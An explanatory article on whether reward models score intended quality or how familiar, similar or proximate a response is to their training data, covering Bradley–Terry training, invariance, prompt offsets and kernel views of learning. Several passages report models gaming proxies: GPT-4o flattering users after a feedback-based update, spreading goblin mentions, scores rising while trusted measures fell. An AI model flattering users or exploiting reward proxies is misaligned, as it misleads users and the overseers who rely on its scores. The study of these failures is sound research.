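# Whether reward models track intended quality or the proximity and similarity of the cases they score

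## Reward models and three ways a case can be near

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, usually a language model, which generates text. The score stands in for a human reader's judgement of that text. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a reward model can score answers throughout a training run. Reward models became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, as part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

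Designers want a reward model's score to follow an intended quality, such as helpfulness or medical accuracy. But the score can also rise because the wording is common, because the text resembles something in the training data, or because it concerns people and languages that the data cover well. In each of these senses, a case can be near the data behind the model without being better in the way designers intended. How far reward models track nearness rather than quality is an empirical question, but both terms need to be defined first.

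### Learning from pairs

A reward model takes a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and a response, and outputs a single number. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran ten openly available reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. The models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One of the smaller models scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "Hitler" at −9.5.

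Developers usually build such a scorer from an existing language model. The model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation, which also carries information about the tokens before it. A small added layer converts the last token's hidden representation into the score. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, consist of such a layer on top of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

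The training data are pairs. For each prompt an annotator, or sometimes another AI model, compares two responses and marks one as better. That one is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. Training adjusts the model so that chosen responses score above rejected ones, using a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

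The sigmoid converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns an 82% chance that the annotator picked the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator picked the first response and 1.70 if not, and the larger loss produces a stronger correction. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself.

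For that reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by calibration, downstream behaviour and pairwise accuracy on data not seen in training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, with one right response among four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model in its table scored 84.1 overall, but only 66.3 on prompts with precise constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". Accuracy can also depend on wording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) flipped a leading reward model's preference by changing a few words without changing the meaning.

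### Where the scores go

Reward models have the largest consequences when they are used in training. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Developers can use an existing reward model for this. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains a language model against the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 78.4 overall and 50.0 on precise constraints in the table of Malik and colleagues.

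Best-of-n selection requires no training of the language model. The model writes n responses, and the developer keeps only the one the reward model scores highest; in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), n was 16. Developers also use reward models to filter data, keeping high-scoring texts for later training, and to evaluate language models. The production system in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) uses reward models both to guide training and to compute win rates, the share of comparisons that one version of a chatbot wins. Its developers added a second type of reward model for evaluation, partly to catch responses that merely exploit the first, but this would not reveal a quirk that both types share.

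An LLM judge does similar work without the added scoring layer. It is an ordinary language model prompted to rate or compare responses. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that asks for an impartial comparison of two answers on points such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, distinguish pointwise judging (a score for one text), pairwise judging (the better of two) and listwise judging (a ranking of several). The distinction between judges and reward models has become less clear. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, uses a generative reward model, a language model further trained on preference data, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. Much of the evidence about nearness comes from LLM judges, and it should be applied to reward models with care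 because a judge has no scoring layer fitted to chosen and rejected pairs.

### Intended quality and its labels

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call reward models proxies for the designer's objective. With preference data, developers write guidelines, crowdworkers interpret them and make choices, and the model is trained to fit those choices as labels. The labels are evidence about intended quality, which is what the designers want the score to measure, but they can be wrong.

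*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an annotator may reward confidence in a false answer. Annotators also read the instructions differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. When they dropped the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They still expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and see the problem in contested and value-laden cases.

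The problem also appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, though it blamed a combination of changes. A scorer that predicted those clicks perfectly would have had excellent pairwise accuracy but would not have measured the quality OpenAI wanted.

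The scores can also differ from the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took answers to ordinary queries, such as one about the health benefits of exercise, and had a language model rewrite them to be, for example, longer, vaguer or more technical. Across reward models and LLM judges, the preferred version differed from the human majority's choice in 39.4% of cases.

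### Familiarity, similarity and proximity

Familiarity is how common or predictable a text is to a given model. The usual measure starts from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The surprise score of a text is the average negative log-probability per token:

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens), for a text of T tokens

A low surprise score means the text is predictable. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the surprise score. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable LLM judges found various answers. The average surprise was 0.69 for answers from a model of the judge's own family and 1.38 for answers from other families. These scores correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, roughly equivalent to guessing among two and four equally likely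 tokens. According to *OPT-Engine* (2026), low perplexity goes with standard terms and simple syntax, and high perplexity goes with jargon, nested constraints and unconventional phrasing. Perplexity does not measure whether the text is true.

Similarity is how close a case is to particular other cases, such as training examples or a judge's own writing. Reward models arguably measure similarity by design. Lambert describes the common type of reward model as predicting whether a text was "close to a 'preferred' piece of text from the training comparisons". Proximity is how close the people, places or language in a case are to those that dominate the training data.

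A user might ask whether it is safe to combine ibuprofen and paracetamol. Two answers could give the same advice and differ only in how familiar their wording is. A stock answer would be "Yes, most adults can safely take ibuprofen and paracetamol together, as long as they do not exceed the recommended dose of either." An unusual one would be "Yes. Most adults may swallow the pair at one sitting, each within the ceiling printed on its own box."

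Suppose the training set contains one chosen response about painkillers, on a different pair of drugs, and that it reads "the two rub along nicely, provided neither breaks its packet's limit". An answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol that borrows this wording is very similar to a training example, but it is still odd English. A Scots version would be "Aye, maist grown folk can tak the twa thegither, sae lang as they dinna gang ower the dose for either ane." Scots is rare in most training data, so both proximity and familiarity drop. Proximity can also drop alone, as when the user mentions living in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and the stock answer still fits word for word.

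| Version of the answer | Familiarity | Similarity in wording to the training example | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrasing | high | low | high |
| Unusual phrasing | low | low | high |
| Wording borrowed from the training example | low | high | high |
| Scots | low | low | low |
| Stock phrasing, user in Lilongwe | high | low | low |

Whether answers are equal in quality always depends on the stated purpose and reader. If the designers intend medical correctness, all five should score about the same. Malik and colleagues test for something like this with questions that have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". With a good reward model, the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between one right answer and another. If the designers intend usefulness to the person asking, the Scots version is a fine answer to a question in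 Scots and a worse one for a reader who knows no Scots.

The differences in the table also appear in measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports a summarisation model that gave lower perplexity to news items from a foreign dataset than to items from its own training dataset, so predictable text need not be close to the training data. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, an answer's predictability to a judge helped to forecast the judge's choice, while a general measure of stylistic similarity did not (p = 0.91). That measure would miss surface habits such as frequent use of lists, so the result does not rule out every kind of similarity. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages, and that differences in perplexity explained only part of this preference,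 with proximity of language having a separate effect.

### What a system learns from its score

A small bonus for nearness can have large effects once the score is used for selection or training. Suppose the stock answer about painkillers scores 2.0 and the unusual one 1.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the stock answer has a 0.525 probability of being preferred, which is close to a coin toss. But best-of-n selection keeps the higher-scoring answer however small the gap, so it picks the stock answer over the unusual one every time. Training builds the preference into the language model, which learns to produce whatever scores higher, regardless of why.

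From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward tended to score outputs with creature words above outputs to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but the mentions also spread to responses outside that setting. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), one reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

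Goblins are harmless and easy to spot, but a drift towards stock phrasing or away from dialect would be much harder to notice, because the score that developers watch would go up. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the reward came from written grading criteria. The training score climbed to 72%, but a more trusted measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600.

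Picking the most accurate scorer does not reliably prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models trained against two versions of a generative reward model that reasons before it scores, one with preference training and one off the shelf. The language model trained against the preference-trained version reached a higher peak, 803 on the study's reference rating, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the one trained against the off-the-shelf version was at 542. In a separate comparison, the scorer with the best accuracy on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train against.

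## What it means for a score to track quality

A score tracks intended quality if it would stay the same when only nearness changed (invariance) and would rise or fall with quality when nearness was held fixed (responsiveness). This is a stricter standard than high benchmark accuracy, which a reward model can achieve by measuring something that usually accompanies quality.

A case with quality q and nearness n receives the score s(q, n). Invariance requires s(q, n) = s(q, n′) for all n and n′, so the score depends on q alone. Responsiveness then requires the score to rise whenever q rises. A scorer with both properties ranks any two cases by quality, regardless of nearness. No trained model will have both properties exactly, so the practical questions are how far a model departs from them and on which cases.

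### From knowledge to predictors

The term "track" comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, argues that a true belief is knowledge only if it depends on the fact in two ways. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it, and if it were true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it. The first requirement corresponds to responsiveness and the second to invariance. In one of his cases, newspapers report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. Only one reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick holds that this reader does not know the dictator is dead, because the denials would have changed his mind. Similarly, a reward model might give a correct answer a high score that would fall sharply if someone reworded the answer.

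Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, objects to the tracking theory of knowledge with the case of a patient who trusts a medical test that all the available evidence discredits. The evidence happens to be misleading and the test accurate, so the patient's belief tracks the disease, but it hardly seems to be knowledge. This objection concerns justification, which a scorer does not need. Another of Barrington's points applies to scorers. A grandmother judges her grandson's health by watching him run about. If her method is defined as "watching him zip around", he has to zip around even in the imagined case where he is ill, so she could never notice the illness. A responsiveness test would have the same defect if it held nearness fixed by keeping every word of an answer the same, because the quality could not change either.

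Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give invariance a formal definition. Let f be a predictor, X a text and Z a property that should not affect the prediction. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

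apart from exceptions with probability zero. For example, a tool that detects positive and negative sentiment should give the same result for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". For a reward model, f is the score and Z is nearness.

The equation has to hold for each text separately. Equal average scores for familiar and unfamiliar answers are not enough, because a scorer could overrate some unfamiliar answers and underrate others by the same amount. This makes invariance hard to check in ordinary data, where each text exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that any invariant predictor must show in such data. Some predictors that are not invariant also show these patterns, so direct evidence requires a second version of the text.

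### Four imagined scorers

Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A scorer that gives every answer a 3 is perfectly invariant, but it is useless because its scores don't respond to quality.

A nearest-neighbour scorer finds the training example most similar to the new case and copies its score. Suppose the training data contain the stock answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol, with a high score. An answer that says "most adults can safely take ibuprofen and warfarin together" has almost the same wording, so it gets the same score, even though warfarin is a blood thinner and the combination can cause serious bleeding. Correct advice in unusual wording might be closest to a badly rated example and get a low score. This scorer is therefore neither invariant nor responsive. It could still do well on a benchmark whose answers resemble the training data, because similar answers are often of similar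 quality.

A perfect scorer gives each answer a score equal to its true quality, or one that always rises with quality. Another scorer mixes quality with familiarity, a measure of nearness: score = 2 × quality + familiarity.

| Scorer | When only nearness changes | When only quality improves |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | score stays the same | score stays the same |
| Nearest-neighbour | score can change | score can stay the same |
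| Perfect | score stays the same | score rises |
| 2 × quality + familiarity | score changes if familiarity does | score rises |

The mixed scorer is responsive and gives quality twice the weight of familiarity, but it can still rank a worse answer above a better one. A better but unfamiliar answer, with quality 2 and familiarity 0, scores 4, while a worse but familiar one, with quality 1 and familiarity 3, scores 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 1 gives the worse answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The order reverses whenever the worse answer's lead in familiarity is more than twice the better answer's lead in quality.

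Benchmark accuracy would reveal little of the mixed scorer's reliance on familiarity. Suppose quality and familiarity each run from 0 to 3 in whole steps and every combination is equally common. Among pairs that differ in quality, the mixed scorer ranks the better answer higher about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. It fails only when the better answer leads by one point of quality and trails by at least two points of familiarity. On a benchmark without such pairs, its accuracy would be 100%.

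Ordinary training can produce a scorer like this. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator's choice between responses i and j as

log-odds of choosing i = β × (quality of i − quality of j) + (bias towards i − bias towards j).

Under Bradley–Terry, the difference in scores equals the log-odds of the choice. β measures how closely the annotator attends to quality, and the bias could be a steady preference for familiar formats. If β is the same for every pair, the scores β × quality + bias fit these choices exactly. The mixed scorer is the case where β = 2 and the bias is familiarity. A perfect fit to the labels is therefore not evidence that the scores track quality. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate quality from attention and bias without further assumptions, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

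### Shifts, reversals and lost accuracy

Nearness can affect scores in several ways, with different consequences. Suppose two English answers have quality 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 2 and 4. Someone then translates them into Scots for a user who reads both languages equally well, so the answers' quality stays the same.

If the model takes one point off anything in Scots, the translations score 1 and 3. The better answer still scores higher, so this shift in scores matters only if someone compares the Scots answers with English ones or applies a fixed cut-off.

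A three-point penalty would also keep the two Scots answers in the same order. But if the better answer is in Scots and the worse one is in English, they score 1 and 2, so the ranking reverses and best-of-n selection would return the worse answer.

The model might instead give both Scots answers a 3. Their average would then match the English pair's, so comparing averages would show no bias against Scots, even though the scores no longer distinguish the good Scots answer from the bad one. This loss of accuracy far from familiar cases is a failure of responsiveness, whereas the shift and the reversal are failures of invariance.

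These effects need different measurements. Comparing the scores of two versions of an answer reveals a shift, but a test of rankings, such as reWordBench, does not detect shifts that leave the order unchanged. Detecting lost accuracy requires pairs of unfamiliar answers whose relative quality is known. A model can also be responsive on everyday English questions but not on others, so a single figure for the whole dataset may hide the problem.

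### When nearness is part of quality

Some kinds of proximity are worth rewarding, such as familiar wording, which is usually easier to understand. A patient who asks about chest pain is better served by "heart attack" than by "myocardial infarction". If the designers want answers that patients can follow, a reward model that scores the common term higher is tracking quality.

Invariance allows this because it applies only when quality stays fixed. Familiar wording can raise a score by making an answer clearer, which is legitimate, or it can raise the score directly. Changing the reader can help separate these two effects. A cardiologist understands both terms equally well, so the preference for "heart attack" should shrink or disappear when the prompt makes clear that a cardiologist is asking. If the preference stays just as strong, clarity is probably not the reason for it.

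If a user wants a reply in Scots, the Scots version is better even though it is less familiar, and a scorer that rates standard English higher fails to track quality. Another user might write in Scots but want formal English for a job application.

According to Veitch and colleagues, whether a dependence is spurious is likewise a judgement about the particular use. One of their examples is a model that predicts how helpful readers will find a product review. Its designers might not want the reviewer's sentiment to affect the prediction, but an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A predictor that is completely invariant to sentiment cannot use that extra detail, even where it would be useful. Similarly, a reward model with no sensitivity to familiarity could not take into account the clarity that familiar wording brings.

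Designers who find that their model favours stock phrasing could declare stock phrasing to be part of quality, and then no test could count against the model. Writing down the purpose and the intended reader before running the test guards against this.

### Which score comparisons mean anything

Both conditions refer to a score staying the same or changing, but not every difference between two scores is meaningful. Bradley–Terry training allows a different constant to be added to the scores for each prompt, a larger problem than the single constant for all scores that Lambert describes.

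The proof is short. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Choose any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Each training pair consists of two responses to one prompt, so adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt x doesn't change the difference between their scores. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so the scores with and without the offset give every training pair the same probability and have the same loss. No amount of such data can therefore determine the offset.

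Sports rankings have the same limitation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a global ranking is possible only if a chain of comparisons links any two competitors. If two tennis leagues never play each other, their results cannot show which has the better players. In reward-model data, responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons cannot show which of two responses to different prompts is better.

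A neural network cannot set each prompt's offset independently, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. But the loss does not correct a wrong offset. By contrast, a model trained on ratings must predict specific values, such as a 4 for one response and a 1 for another, so it is penalized if it shifts all of a prompt's scores up or down.

When a reward model is trained only on pairs, its invariance and responsiveness to prompt changes are best judged by the differences between its scores for responses to the same prompt. Suppose a user in London asks about painkillers, and a good and a bad answer score 2.0 and 0.5. When the user lives in Lilongwe, the same answers score 1.2 and −0.3. Both scores have fallen by 0.8, but the gap between them is still 1.5. The fall could be a prompt offset, which shifts the scores of all answers equally and doesn't affect which one the user gets, rather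 than a bias against users in Malawi. It would be more worrying if the gap shrank to 0.2.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out more generally what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In the paper's setting, an agent moves through a sequence of states and collects a reward at each step. Unlimited comparisons between whole sequences, with errors that follow a formula equivalent to Bradley–Terry, determine the total reward of every possible sequence up to one shared constant. There is only one constant because the comparisons include pairs of sequences with different starting states, whereas preference data for language models compare responses to the same prompt.

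If annotators err more often when two sequences are close in value, their error rate shows how large the difference is, whereas error-free choices would show only which sequence was better. This holds only if the assumed formula for the errors is right, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be exactly true. The comparisons also don't constrain the rewards for steps that the agent could never reach in training, so if it later meets very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

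Even between responses to the same prompt, a small gap in scores is ambiguous. Xing divides hard comparisons into those where the responses are about equally good and those where the difference is difficult to see. If annotators overlook a subtle medical error, they will split roughly evenly between a safe answer and a dangerous one, and the reward model will learn nearly equal scores for the two.

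Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators slightly prefer A to B and A to C, with log-odds of 0.1 for each pair, but they see the difference between B and C much more clearly and prefer B with log-odds of 0.5. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. It ranks B above A, even though most annotators chose the better response in every pair.

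### Selecting responses across prompts

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity in a reward function is harmless if every version consistent with the data leads to the same result in use. A prompt offset, which shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, is harmless in best-of-n selection and when comparing two language models on the same prompts. It can matter when a developer filters a pool of responses to many prompts, because it raises or lowers all the responses to one prompt relative to the rest.

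*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect on filtering. Its main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with four responses to each that human annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored the responses, and the researchers kept each model's top 30%, or 454 responses. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's general level from the scores of its four responses. They estimated that level by averaging the reward model's scores for twelve other responses to the prompt, written by two small language models. The subtraction left the ranking within every prompt unchanged.

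Responses selected by raw score had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It changed 23% to 50% of the selected responses, and the replacements had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced. The adjusted scores selected fewer responses to the prompts with the best answers and more to the prompts with the worst.

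So the offsets in these models were informative, even though Bradley–Terry training does not enforce them. The loss was between 0.15 and 0.33 points for the three of the six models that had learned only from pairs. A plausible explanation is that features that help separate good responses from bad ones within a prompt also carry some information across prompts.

The result largely held in other tests. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, selected sets that were 0.10 and 0.22 points less helpful after the subtraction. On a test of whether responses followed precise instructions, the share that did fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. The effect was smaller on news summaries, where four models clearly did worse, one had a small drop that could be chance, and one barely changed.

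Offsets can be informative without being accurate. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found almost no difference between prompts in average human ratings, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Most of the reward models they examined also gave clearly lower scores to responses to longer prompts, though the human ratings showed no clear difference. Fixed cut-offs also carried over poorly. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2, though HelpSteer2's responses come from different sources and may differ in quality.

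It is also unclear how much improving the filtering helps the models trained on the data. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with either the raw or the adjusted scores and found no difference in the results.

They had more success training reward models to get the offsets right. Using human ratings, they trained small reward models in three ways: with each prompt's correct average rating as part of the target, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and with no target for the average. At the larger size, 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on correct averages selected responses that were 0.12 points more helpful than those selected by the models with no target for the average. Yet the models with no such target had higher pairwise accuracy within prompts, 76.1% against 75.3%, so a developer who chose between them by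 pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering.

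## How training carries a score over to similar cases

Most responses that a reward model scores in use were not in its training data, so their scores depend on how training on other cases carried over to them. In the common design, a small added layer turns the hidden representation into a score, and simple algebra shows how training on one case changes the score of another.

### One training step

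Let h be the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and let u be the weights of the added layer, one for each number in h. The score is the dot product u·h, which multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. Suppose at first that developers freeze the language model and train only u. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this arrangement, with h from a frozen copy of Google's open language model Gemma 2.

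For one training pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log p, where p = sigmoid(u·h_chosen − u·h_rejected) is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Gradient descent moves u a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

new u = u + η (1 − p) (h_chosen − h_rejected)

Here η is the step size. The factor 1 − p is close to 1 when the model had the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it was confidently right. Taking the dot product with the representation of some other case, h_new, gives the effect on that case:

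change in score = η (1 − p) × h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula. A new case's score rises if its representation aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one.

Suppose u = 0, η = 1, h_chosen = (1, 0, 0) and h_rejected = (0, 1, 0). Both responses start with a score of 0, so p is 0.5 and the first training step changes u to (0.5, −0.5, 0). A new case at (0.9, 0.1, 0), close to the chosen response, then scores 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4, while an equally good case at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. A second step on the same pair raises the first case's score to about 0.62. The other case stays at 0 however long training on this pair continues, because the two training responses have the same third number.

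Features that the chosen and rejected responses share cancel out in training. If both are in English and about painkillers, a new answer gains nothing from being in English or about painkillers. Resembling the training data therefore raises a new answer's score only if the answer is more like the chosen responses than the rejected ones.

### Similarity in what respect

Over a whole training run the steps add up to

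score of new case = u₀·h_new + Σ aᵢ (h_new·h_chosen,i − h_new·h_rejected,i)

where u₀ holds the starting weights, the sum runs over the training pairs, and aᵢ is the total of η(1 − p) over all the steps that used pair i. A dot product is one measure of similarity: it is large when two vectors point the same way, though it also grows with their length. The learned part of the score is therefore a weighted sum of similarities to training cases, even if the model has memorised none of them. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that such a sum and the trained weights are two descriptions of one predictor. The weights let a developer discard the training examples, while the sum compares each new case with all of them.

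A reward model of the form u·h can track quality and similarity at once, since even a perfect scorer of this form would be a weighted sum of similarities. How well it tracks quality depends on whether its representation places good responses close to other good responses in the directions that training uses.

Suppose the chosen response above was a safe answer about combining painkillers and the rejected response was a dangerous one, so that u is again (0.5, −0.5, 0) after one step. The table shows four new answers under two imagined representations, one that groups answers mainly by wording and another mainly by the advice they give.

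| New answer | Grouped by wording | Score | Grouped by advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, stock phrasing | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.4 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.4 |
| Dangerous, stock phrasing | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.3 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | −0.4 |
| Safe, in Scots | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Dangerous, in Scots | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | −0.4 |

Both halves use the same training pair and training rule. With the first representation, the dangerous answer in stock phrasing outscores the safe answer in Scots, and the two Scots answers tie. With the second, the model ranks the Scots answers correctly despite seeing no Scots in training.

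Two answers with the same representation get the same score, whatever u is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) analyses this limit together with a second one, which remains even if every response has its own representation. Suppose that two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under Bradley–Terry, the score differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A would each have to be log 2, about 0.69, but they always add up to zero, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

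The training pairs matter too, because they determine which directions in the representation affect the score. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the ideal Bradley–Terry score when the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two sources. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency among the chosen responses and its frequency among the rejected ones. A response that makes up 6% of the chosen and 2% of the rejected answers to a prompt would score log 3, or about 1.1, whatever the reason for the imbalance. Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can arrange this independence by using a "good" generator for the chosen responses and a "bad" one for the rejected responses. But then any habit that distinguishes the two generators, such as using more lists,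 affects the ideal score in the same way as a difference in quality.

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that in several reward models, the further apart two responses were in the hidden representation, the more their scores tended to differ. Some correlation is unsurprising because the models compute the score from the representation, and a difference in score need not be a difference in quality. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear layers on frozen representations from models that handle images and text. These made strong reward models for image captions, but the signals each added layer learned depended on the training comparisons and on which layer of the frozen model it read. Models with similar benchmark scores could specialise in different things. A single representation can evidently support several arrangements of the same cases.

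### When training changes the representation

An obvious objection is that developers usually train the whole model, so h changes along with u and the similarities are no longer fixed. The one-step formula still has a counterpart. Replace h with g, the list of numbers that describes how the score responds to a tiny change in each of the model's parameters. For a small step,

change in score ≈ η (1 − p) × g_new·(g_chosen − g_rejected)

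When only u can change, g equals h. Razin and colleagues point out that when everything can change, the original terms remain, but updating the representation adds others, which depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these changes over a whole training run. A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparing a new case with stored training cases. He proves that, in the limit of very small steps, the trained model equals the starting model plus a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to the training cases. Similarity means the dot product of the two cases' g vectors, accumulated over training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extend the result to steps of ordinary size, with an error term that depends on the squares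 of the step sizes.

The general theorem has several limits. Domingos acknowledges that the weights in his sum depend on the new case as well as on the training cases, which Courtois and colleagues find difficult to interpret. They prefer to state the theorem for a single moment of training, when the rate of change of the model's output is exactly a weighted sum of similarities. Two cases can also have similar g vectors without looking alike. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which have similar g vectors however far apart they are. The theorem also covers every model trained in this way, including one that tracks quality perfectly, so it cannot show that a particular reward model fails to track quality.

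Even granting the objection, each small training step carries a score over to whatever cases the model currently treats as similar. But developers can't assume that the original language model will show them which cases those are. Training might move safe answers in Scots closer to safe answers in English, or further away.

How much the similarities change during training has to be measured. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found that similarities computed before training could often describe how language models learned tasks such as topic classification, when the task was written as a prompt. Its formula for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, depends on the signs of the gradients and covers only early training.

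Changes to the representation can also do harm. The added layer usually starts with random weights, and *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that training through it can distort what the language model had already learned, making the reward model perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. The paper proposes keeping the original text-generating layer and training the model both to rank the pairs correctly and to remain able to generate text.

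### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues tested how much the route from representation to score matters. They call the design with an added scoring layer an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no such layer and derives its score from the probability that a language model gives to the whole response:

score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

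β is a fixed positive number. If training triples the probability of a response and β is 0.1, the response scores 0.11. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model, produces an implicit reward model as a by-product. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and the same loss, yet earlier studies had found that implicit models usually rank new responses less accurately.

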